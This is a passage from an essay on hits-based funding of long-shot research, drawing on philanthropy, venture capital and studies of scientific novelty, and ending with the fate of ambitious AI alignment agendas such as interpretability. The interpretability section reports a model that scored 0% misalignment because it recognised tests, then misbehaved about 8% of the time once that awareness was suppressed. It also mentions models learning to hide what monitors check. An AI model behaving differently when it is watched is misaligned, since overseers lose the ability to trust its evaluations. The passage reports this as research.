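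The contraceptive pill is a better example of a philanthropist making the difference. In the 1950s the American government, medical institutions and drug companies all avoided contraceptive research, and Katharine McCormick paid almost the entire cost of developing the pill, according to PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)*. Thirty states still restricted the sale and use of contraceptives, so other funders had reasons to stay away that were unrelated to whether the research would succeed. This is the best kind of neglect for a funder to find, because it isn't evidence that the idea is bad. People mostly avoid agent foundations, by contrast, because they doubt that it will work or can't see how to make progress.

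The rewritten essay adds the example of the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the March of Dimes despite scientific scepticism. But polio research was popular, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Salk, Sabin and the Race Against Polio* describes government, corporate and private money flowing into research institutes. Salk was also confident because he had already made an influenza vaccine from killed virus and believed the same principle would work for polio, according to the Science History Institute's *Jonas Salk and Albert Bruce Sabin*.

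The same principle had failed before. Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine* describes two vaccines that researchers tried in 1935, one of which used killed virus. According to a University of Pennsylvania timeline, the researchers vaccinated nearly 20,000 children, and nine children in the trials died, reportedly of polio. Someone choosing among polio projects in 1936 might reasonably have given up on killed-virus vaccines. This supports Karnofsky's view that a funder should sometimes back an idea that experts doubt, but the list of successes leaves out the deaths in the earlier trials.

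The foundation's best scientific example from its own grants is David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which it first supported in 2017. Baker had trouble finding steady funding to design proteins with machine learning. His laboratory later built widely used design tools, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The method was unproven in 2017, but Baker was already a leader in his field, so a funder did not need unusual foresight to see that he might do something important.

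Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could suppress malaria mosquitoes, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but the American government never authorised most of the proposed funding. Many of its science projects ended without advancing their fields, and others stalled. The foundation deserves credit for publishing these cases, but it doesn't say how many there are or what share of its money they took.

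### The missing failures

Most of the historical cases come from people who were looking for successes. The collection began with a casebook of what its editors considered 100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900, and Karnofsky, writing for what became Open Philanthropy, found few histories that recorded failures. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* project then commissioned studies of cases that looked at first glance like strong examples of impact. Such studies can show how a success happened and whether a donor caused it, but not how often similar attempts succeed, because nobody collected those attempts.

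Funders can apply the label "success" loosely. *Seven Philanthropic Wins* (Budiman, 2024) describes the cases after which the foundation named rooms in its San Francisco office. One is deworming, whose long-term effects Budiman says remain uncertain.

Karnofsky raised the problem of survivorship bias in a footnote and argued that his examples did not come from a huge number of possibilities, since each donor would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This partly answers the problem, because it suggests that there were not thousands of other donors like McCormick who funded contraceptive research and failed. But someone choosing examples in hindsight can also choose among issues, and many issues had prominent donors who achieved little.

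He also argued that a portfolio containing one such success and many similar failures would still do very well. This is clearly true for a success as large as the Green Revolution. A grant that returns 1,000 times its cost can pay for 999 failures of the same size. But a funder can't assume that its portfolio will contain one, and a list of winners doesn't show how rare they are. With grants like these, the funder makes ten times its money on average if one in 100 succeeds, but loses nine-tenths of it if only one in 10,000 does.

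People have tried to find out how often hits-based giving produces a hit. Open Philanthropy asked several scholars about efforts to influence policy and concluded that it would not find a systematic study of a large number of them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Hurford proposed a broader study in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who carried it out. The study would compare large funders that take big risks with large funders that prefer proven programmes, using grants from 1975 to 2000. Two judges would rank 40 grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford dropped the project in August 2017 because most of the big foundations had no public digital records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

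*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is a smaller attempt that got further. It tracks the outcomes of 23 grants, many of them speculative, from a fund that supports work on AI risk and other long-term problems. Each grant had been made at least two years earlier.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
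| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere summarises this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he finds intuitively disappointing, though he says it may mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate is 48% by number of grants, and would be 74% if all six unknown cases had gone well. The evaluation was one person's judgement, based mainly on brief internet searches, and it left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

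These rates are far too high for a fund whose grants fail nine times out of ten, so "success" here must mean something much smaller than a hit. One of the six best results came from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere could not say whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better than others. That helps a funder who wants projects to go as planned, but is little help in finding an agenda nobody has tried.

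Open Philanthropy is committed to hits-based giving, but one lesson it drew from its early years was that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which favours well-tested health programmes, were increasingly hard to beat. That lesson applies to grants meant to help people today, so it can't settle how to prevent a future catastrophe.

### The comparison with venture capital

Venture capital returns are much better documented. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) cites figures for investment rounds rather than companies: 65% of rounds failed to return the money invested,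 and 4% returned more than ten times as much.

These very uneven returns support Karnofsky's claim that a portfolio with many losing investments can still do well, but they don't support a 90% failure rate. The typical venture investment is much closer to a coin toss than to a long shot, and about half of the gross return comes from companies outside the top 6%.

Experienced investors also can't say which of their companies will be the big winners. Kerr and colleagues obtained records from a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade, including the scores its partners gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was only 0.1, and companies that did extremely well had started with much the same scores as those that failed. The data cover only companies the partners had already chosen, so they may still have been good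 at rejecting hopeless ones. This suggests that alignment funders should screen out weak proposals and back several of the rest, without putting much trust in the ranking among them.

Venture investors can live with such poor foresight because market prices show them when they were wrong. Later funding rounds put a price on a company along the way, and its sale or stock market listing puts a price on the result. Philanthropists get no comparable feedback. If a theory of agents made some future AI system slightly safer, nobody would receive a payment that measured the improvement, so its funders would have to judge their own success. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, while a research grant can leave the world worse off, as the 1935 polio trials show.

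How soon a funder learns whether a project is likely to work may matter more than either. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 after costs, so the test is worth buying for less than $89. The investor can profit from the long shot because the test lets them drop the project in the other nine cases out of ten before spending the $110.

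Venture capitalists choose their industries with this in mind. They briefly invested heavily in biofuels and solar power, found that such ventures had to build large plants before anyone knew whether they would be profitable, and mostly withdrew from energy production. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found a similar but broader shift. As some early experiments became cheaper, investors gave small sums to more startups and abandoned more of them. They moved money towards ideas they could test quickly, and the share going to complex technologies fell.

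Some alignment agendas suit that style of funding. AE Studio's prototypes are cheap, and a few months may be enough to show whether one improves a current model. A theory meant for AI systems more capable than people is more like the biofuel plant, because even early results take years of work and may not show whether it will succeed. Investors who depend on hits have mostly learned to avoid projects like that.

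## Risk and novelty in science: what the studies found

Scientists, like investors, choose between projects that will probably produce something and projects that may produce nothing for years. We have much more data on scientists' choices than on investors', because databases record the topics, references and citations of tens of millions of papers. But projects that fail completely usually produce no paper, so studies based on these databases tend to make risky research look better than it is.

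### What unusual research earns

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied biomedical chemistry, where the US National Library of Medicine tags each abstract in its database with the chemicals it discusses. They linked two chemicals if the same abstract mentioned both, and used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a map of these links that grew over time. A "jump" paper adds a chemical that is not yet on the map. A "new" paper adds no chemical but links two known ones for the first time, and a "repeat" paper only revisits existing links.

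Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links between chemicals in published work were repeats, and fewer than 2% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though untried links between known chemicals grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times. Many untried links must be chemically pointless, but researchers still do not seem to have responded to the larger choice.

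The riskier papers attracted more attention. In their first three years, repeat papers received 8.38 citations on average, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. Citations were also less predictable for the rarer strategies. To find out whether the extra citations make up for the extra failures, Foster and colleagues considered a scientist who cares only about average citations. That scientist should be indifferent between a jump and a repeat project when:

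P(jump is published) × 12.90 = P(repeat is published) × 8.38

A jump project therefore breaks even if it is 65% as likely as a repeat project to end in a paper. For a new project the figure is 76%. Foster and colleagues thought the real odds were probably worse than that, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the risk. But they were guessing at the odds, because they had no data on unpublished projects. If 90% of repeat projects end in a paper, a jump project needs a 58% chance of producing one to break even, which may be realistic in some kinds of chemistry and far too optimistic in others.

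Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take risks anyway because they hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. This fits a convex reward, but a list of prizewinners leaves out scientists who took risks and failed. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are just luckier.

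Other researchers measure how unusual a paper is by its references. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), by Uzzi and three colleagues, covers 17.9 million papers from all fields. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, Uzzi and colleagues calculated whether papers cite the two together more or less often than chance would predict. They then classified each paper by its typical pair and its most unusual pairs. They defined a "hit" as a paper in the top 5% for citations after eight years.

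| | Typical pair highly conventional | Typical pair less conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Includes unusual pairs | 9.1% are hits | 5.3% are hits |
| No unusual pairs | 5.8% are hits | 2.1% are hits |

The most successful papers, about 7% of the total, added a few unusual combinations to very conventional foundations. Papers that were unusual throughout did only about as well as average. For long shots, this favours bringing a strange idea into a well-developed method, as AE Studio tries to do with its prototypes, over starting again from foundations that few people share.

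Wang, Veugelers and Stephan introduced a stricter measure in 2017. It counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gives more weight to pairs from distant fields. Of about 660,000 research articles from 2001, 89% had no such pair. Over the next 15 years, citation counts varied more among the most novel 1% of articles in each field than among articles with no new pair. The most novel articles had 18% higher odds of being in the most-cited tenth, rather than in the middle, and 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher.

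Highly novel articles succeeded late, and mostly through citations from outside their own fields. In the first three years, they were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the top 1% most cited, but they moved ahead in the fourth year and their lead kept growing. They had no clear advantage in citations from their own field, but their odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields were 95% higher. A funder who asked researchers in an agenda's own field for their opinion after two years could easily miss this kind of success. This is good evidence for patience, at least with published work.

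The advantage is still modest, since odds 57% higher than 1% give a highly novel article only about a 1.6% chance of reaching the top 1%. Counting only the biggest hits also hardly changes Foster's break-even point. A highly novel project has a better chance of producing a top-1% paper only if it is at least 64% as likely as an ordinary project to be published. Uzzi's hit rates give the same 64% threshold for adding unusual pairs to an otherwise conventional paper.

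If a long-shot alignment project has a 5% chance of success and an incremental one has an 80% chance, the long shot's success has to be worth 16 times as much for the two to have equal expected value. In these three datasets, unusual papers do only about one and a half times as well as ordinary ones. The data therefore show that moderately risky work can be reasonable, but they provide little evidence about projects that fail 19 times out of 20.

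The two journal-based measures may also be poor measures of novelty. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) matched 584 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes with other papers from the same journal, year and subfield. After adjusting for factors such as abstract length and number of references, they found that neither measure distinguished the two groups. Veugelers had helped devise one of the measures, which makes the result more convincing.

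Arts and colleagues did better by counting phrases that had not appeared in any earlier title or abstract, such as "polymerase chain reaction" in a 1986 paper by Kary Mullis. Their method was right about 70% of the papers it classified as Nobel work, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. New combinations of phrases also predicted high citation counts better than unusual pairs of journals, so the earlier studies may have understated the link between novelty and impact. But Nobel Prizes go to new ideas that worked, so this test can't show how many new ideas fail.

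### Large fields and slower turnover

Kitcher's model of divided research assumes that each extra person adds less to a crowded method. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for a similar effect in whole fields, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They found that the most-cited papers are harder to displace in larger fields. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers correlates at 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a field that publishes 100,000.

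Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans propose two causes. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to famous work, so researchers present their ideas as extensions of well-known ones. New ideas also compete with one another. Sand dropped slowly onto a pile can eventually set off a large avalanche, but sand dropped too fast causes many small avalanches that interfere with one another. Something similar may stop any single new idea from spreading through a large field.

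They also used a measure of disruption that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it drew on. Let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. Then:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

D is positive if more later papers cite the work alone than cite it together with its references. The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for fields of different sizes. The last column is the first multiplied by the third, which is roughly the number of highly disruptive papers a field of each size would publish in a year.

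| Papers per year | Share with D above zero | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A paper in a large field is, on average, much less likely to change the field's direction than one in a small field, but the large field still publishes more disruptive papers in total. A field with a hundred times as many papers publishes about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, slightly fewer than the ten times expected under a square-root rule. These figures are evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but they do not imply that adding researchers makes a field produce fewer new ideas.

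Size may not be the cause of slower turnover. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans raise the possibility that a young field tries many directions, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because that direction works. Stable rankings would then be a sign of success. They found that size was associated with slower turnover even after allowing for the passage of time, but could not exclude this explanation.

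Missing data can also distort the measure of disruption. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used the measure in a 2023 study and reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Holst and colleagues, attributes this decline to flaws in the data. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the highest possible score of 1. If such gaps are more common in old records, science will seem to have become less disruptive even if it has not.

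In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied using their critics' preferred dataset and measure, and excluded every paper without references. They still found a substantial decline. They also count nearly 100 studies that report one, some of which do not use citations. They are defending their own finding, but the decline persists without the suspect papers, which is a good answer to the main objection. The size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

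The case for long shots may not depend much on who is right. Average disruptiveness could fall because fields grow, so a fall would not show that scientists take too few risks. Publication date also explains little of the variation among published papers. Arts and colleagues found that changes within a subfield over time account for about 5% of the variation in new phrases, while differences between papers from the same subfield and year account for 93%. Chu and Evans's last two columns depend on the disputed measure, but their results on rankings and shares of citations do not.

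The technical alignment field is small by these standards. If its roughly 600 staff each published two papers a year, it would be close to the 1,000-paper end of the table, where turnover is fastest. But artificial intelligence as a whole is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and alignment researchers who publish at general AI conferences compete for attention there. A neglected alignment agenda could therefore have trouble getting attention even though its own field is small.

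### How reviewers treat risk

People who want more long shots often blame cautious reviewers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on reviewers in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

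Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The difference between the closest and most distant proposals was about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. Karnofsky wanted funders to rely on people with deep knowledge of a field. A funder who does so should expect those people to be hardest on the work they know best, and should not compare their scores directly with an outsider's.

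Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount. Among the least novel proposals, though, a little more novelty raised the score, so reviewers were not against new ideas in general. The penalty for high novelty is less certain than the result about expertise, because researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

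Averaging reviewers' scores can add to a panel's caution. According to *Choose Your Moments*, science agencies typically rely on these averages, and novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. A proposal that gets 7 out of 10 from each of three reviewers has a higher average than one that gets 10, 8 and 2, even though two reviewers rated the second proposal higher than anyone rated the first.

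Seeing other people's scores may make this worse. In the experiments in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, anonymous evaluators scored proposals and could change their scores after seeing information about others' ratings. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that bad marks from colleagues lower a reviewer's score more than good marks raise it. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress also concluded that risk dominates reviewers' judgements, but it did not use real grant proposals.

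Azoulay and Greenblatt studied a decision with much higher stakes, the renewal of R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH is the largest funder of American biomedical research, and most academic scientists in the field depend on the R01, its standard grant. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete to have it renewed. They examined 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal. They judged how risky each grant had been by looking for four signs of risk in the papers it produced.

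| Sign of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the grant's best-cited and worst-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| At least one highly disruptive paper | 11.1 points lower |
| Large shift from the scientist's own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that other funded scientists in the area were not studying | 4.0 points lower |

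The pattern is consistent, and the most daring applicants may be missing from the data, because these scientists had already won one grant. But Azoulay and Greenblatt say they measured associations, not causes. Reviewers could see how the first grant had turned out, so a panel that turned down someone with one famous paper and several ignored ones may have been reacting to the ignored papers rather than to risk. Some of the gaps shrank when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of a grant's papers, but they did not disappear.

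They then asked whether reviewers were too harsh on risk. Penalising risk is most likely to be a mistake when a project's value is very uncertain, so they looked at newcomers, whose promise is least known. On most measures, the penalty was larger for scientists on their first R01 than for others, and smaller for members of the elite National Academy of Sciences. This pattern is hard to reconcile with reviewers weighing risk sensibly.

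They also found that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to research that patents cited more often. This suggests that risky applicants had to clear a higher bar. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it compares the average risky grant with the average safe one, whereas a fair test would compare grants that only just won renewal. For grants with very uneven papers, the result also reversed once they controlled for the number and quality of the earlier papers.

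Novelty had the opposite effect to risk. NIH panels were more likely to renew grants whose papers used new combinations of topics, while Boudreau's reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The two results may be compatible, because Boudreau's reviewers read untested ideas from people they could not identify, whereas the NIH panels knew the applicants and could see that their new ideas had already led to publications. Panels may be fairly open to novelty once someone else has funded the first attempt.

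### Do the scores predict anything?

A funder might accept some caution from reviewers if they could predict results well. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants. As Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains, they wanted to know whether factors such as an applicant's name and publication history affect panels' decisions. They found that grants with better scores produced more publications and citations, which is evidence that choosing between proposals is not mostly luck.

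*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20% of applications, because panels now have to choose mostly within that range. Among these grants, scores predicted later productivity poorly. *Research Funding* describes the reviewers' ability to predict productivity as "scarcely superior to what would be achieved by random chance". Two smaller NIH studies, of about 400 and 1,500 grants, had also found that scores were weak predictors.

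Both findings can be true. Suppose scores and results had a strong correlation of 0.5 across all applications. Among the top fifth by score, the correlation would fall to about 0.26 because those applications differ much less in quality. Reviewers may be able to tell weak proposals from strong ones but poor at ranking the strong ones. The partners of the venture capital firm in the previous section had the same trouble ranking the companies they had already chosen.

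None of these studies measured what rejected applicants would have done with the money. They also measure success by publications and citations, which favour dependable work. A panel that predicted both perfectly could still reject every project with a small chance of transforming its field. So although Li and Agha's result shows that reviewers are not just guessing, it doesn't show whether they avoid risk.

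### Funders that tolerate failure

Funders can also change what scientists attempt. The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy that funds people instead of particular projects. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. The Hughes investigators produced more hits and more flops, as one would expect if secure funding encourages people to take risks.

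This is probably the most encouraging study for supporters of long shots, but the Institute chooses investigators who seem likely to do exceptional work, and even a careful comparison with other successful scientists can't remove every difference between the two groups. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from tolerance of failure and how much from the money and prestige. A flop here is a paper that few people cite, so society loses little more than the money spent on the research.

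The Institute funded outstanding scientists with established laboratories and left them free to change direction. The study supports giving proven researchers long, flexible funding, as Foster and colleagues also recommend. It does not show that a funder would do well to back improbable projects from people without a track record. For alignment, the nearest equivalent would be five years of salary for someone like Steven Byrnes, rather than a larger grant programme for newcomers with unusual ideas.

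Scientists say they would take more risks if they could. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers funded by Fast Grants, a quick-response funding programme. Of these, 78% said that without constraints from funding agencies they would change their research substantially, for example by testing ideas that others expect to fail. They may be overestimating how much risk they would take, and people who apply for an unconventional grant are not typical scientists.

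The NIH has programmes for high-risk research, such as its Pioneer Award, but they are small. In 2021 it made 106 such awards, worth $329 million over five years. That was 1.4% of the number of R01-type awards and 1.8% of the money. Azoulay and Greenblatt left these grants out of their analysis, so they measured the renewal penalty only for ordinary grants.

### From biomedicine to alignment

Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine, and nearly all of it treats citations as a measure of success. Citations are a weak guide to influence even there. Arts and colleagues cite a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of the papers that people cited had influenced them only slightly. In alignment, citations also depend on how many people work on an agenda. Hundreds of people might build on a good paper about training methods, but perhaps only ten on a good paper about heuristic arguments.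 Citation counts would therefore make neglected agendas look unproductive simply because few people work on them.

Citation totals also measure scientific progress as the sum of many contributions. That suits a field like medicine, where thousands of separate advances improve people's lives. If alignment is closer to a best-shot problem, where the outcome depends mostly on the single best result, a hundred well-cited papers that make present models easier to manage could be worth less than one obscure result that still holds for much more capable systems. The studies are a better guide if progress in alignment is closer to a sum, but they can't help decide whether it is.

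Risky research may not have larger payoffs. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that it does for their analysis but admit that the evidence is limited. They point out that the Human Genome Project had both a very good chance of success and an enormous expected benefit when it began. Because a low chance of success is not evidence of a large payoff, someone proposing a long shot in alignment has to show separately that success would be very valuable.

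The philosopher Adrian Currie addressed fields like alignment more directly in 2019, arguing that research on existential risks, which threaten the survival of humanity, needs more creativity than modern science rewards. Such risks, especially those from new technologies, are complex and hard to study with familiar methods. Currie wants science to be "well-adapted" to its subject, with incentives that fit the problem.

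In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor offers one explanation of how the wrong incentives could persist. She points out that conservative research earns credit dependably, while very original research may earn nothing or give its author a reputation as a crank. If universities hire people with steady records, and those people train the next generation, cautious habits can spread even if nobody wants science to be cautious. Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob describes much the same process in alignment research.

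Currie argues persuasively for new methods, but new methods need not be long shots. Azoulay and Greenblatt illustrate the difference with two medical examples. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, against decades of medical opinion. The idea was highly original but fairly easy to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacterium himself to show that it inflamed his stomach. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours get their blood supply was hard to build on, and few scientists took it up for more than a decade. A field with little money or time for research like Folkman's can still encourage creativity by looking for cheap, quick tests of strange ideas like Marshall's.

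Alignment also has different incentives from the fields that Currie criticises. Its largest foundation has openly supported hits-based giving for a decade, and many of its researchers publish on web forums without waiting for journals. Pressure to be conservative comes more from AI companies with immediate problems and from newcomers' need for quick, visible results. The NIH evidence is most relevant to newcomers, because they faced the larger penalty for risk there too.

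Alignment research is too small a field for large statistical studies, but its size makes abandoned projects easier to trace than in biomedical chemistry, where nobody can find them all. Alignment has had only a few dozen substantial agendas, and several researchers have publicly explained why they abandoned theirs.

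## What became of ambitious alignment agendas

### Interpretability

Few researchers worked on interpretability at first. Around 2020, Chris Olah and a few colleagues proposed reverse-engineering neural networks by finding the features a network detects and the circuits that combine them. If people could do this for a whole model, they could check whether it was planning to deceive them without relying on anything it wrote. The main obstacle was superposition, in which a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described work on superposition as a foundation for larger goals, including interpreting much bigger models.

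Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way past this obstacle by splitting a model's activity into readable features. Each autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a long list of features. Researchers allow only a few features to be active at once, hoping that each will stand for a single concept.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then tested whether they helped detect prompts that ask for something harmful, even when the user disguises the request. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the outcome in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team chose this practical task partly because it expected a detector built from a few clean SAE features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

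The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads all of the model's activity at one point in the network. Both kinds of detector were trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises that were not in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the test prompts. A detector using a single feature could not fit even its training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the test prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

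The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences in its data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods gave similar results on that kind of task too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both that paper and the DeepMind study, so the two findings are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues thought no single negative result was decisive. They were more troubled that, after so much work, it was hard to find tasks where the method clearly beat simpler ones.

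Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was also changing his larger goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says Nanda went from hoping to reverse-engineer models fully to hoping to pick up most of their concepts most of the time, with other safeguards covering what was missed. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are practical tests on current models.

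The team blamed its slow progress partly on how it had measured success. For months it had tried to make autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how accurate the reconstructions had to be to be useful. It learned much more once it applied the autoencoders to a specific task. It also listed persistent obstacles to full understanding, including errors in the reconstructions and "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part.

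*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the new approach with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The subtraction could itself have made the model behave worse, though the DeepMind team doubts it did.

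Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that someone who understands why an alignment method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from current models. He also thought the ambitious agenda had good tests of its own. For example, researchers can remove everything outside a supposed circuit and see whether the model still performs the task. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests proposed so far, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

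As evidence of progress, Gao compared his group's results with work from 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the group trains deliberately sparse models from scratch instead of explaining existing ones, and Gao concedes that this method itself can't scale to the largest models. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

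One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. They asked how the goal differs from pragmatic interpretability if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods provide. They still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because those projects are more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter made the convexity argument that simple monitoring can achieve only a limited amount, because models under pressure may learn to hide what is being monitored, while full understanding could achieve much more. This commenter considered a project promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

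In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny networks, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a test of how far full understanding had come. None had more than 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had worked hard on one with 432 but failed to understand it. Leading models have many billions of parameters, so the original goal is still extremely distant, even if Gao is right that the field is getting closer.

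The pragmatic version has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on a model's internals has to beat methods that don't carry its extra overhead, so research survives by winning that comparison rather than by bringing understanding. It adds that newer tools that put a model's internal activity into words may describe thoughts the model never had. The warning about what proxy tasks select for is fair, but the DeepMind team allows for tasks that test understanding itself, such as asking researchers to find a goal that someone else has secretly trained into a model.

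In May 2026, Shlegeris judged that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety, because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished people had become pragmatic earlier, or had been much more careful about claiming progress towards ambitious goals. The DeepMind team thanks him as one of the people who made its points before it did.

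Braun replied that some interpretability was still among the ambitious work he valued most, though he did not include small improvements to sparse autoencoders. If he is right, much of the waste came from incremental work inside an ambitious agenda. The DeepMind team also gives reasons to think the loss was smaller than Shlegeris suggests. Its members found that their skills carried over to other safety problems, and the field had produced useful tools and discoveries. Nobody knows what these researchers would have done otherwise. Some might have worked on control or evaluations, but others might have been drawn to interpretability as a scientific puzzle and never have joined AI safety without it.

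The size of the agenda probably explains much of the difference between Shlegeris's verdicts on interpretability and on ARC. At the midpoints of Arb Research's estimates, one year of work on reverse engineering uses as much researcher time as 27 years of work on heuristic arguments. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) separately estimates that only 30 to 60 people work on the pragmatic version. A long shot that attracts a large part of the field has to be much more promising than one that occupies five people, because far more researcher time is lost if it fails.

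### Heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. Its agenda also aims to explain neural networks, but through formal arguments that a computer can use to predict what a network will do. These arguments don't have to make sense to a person.

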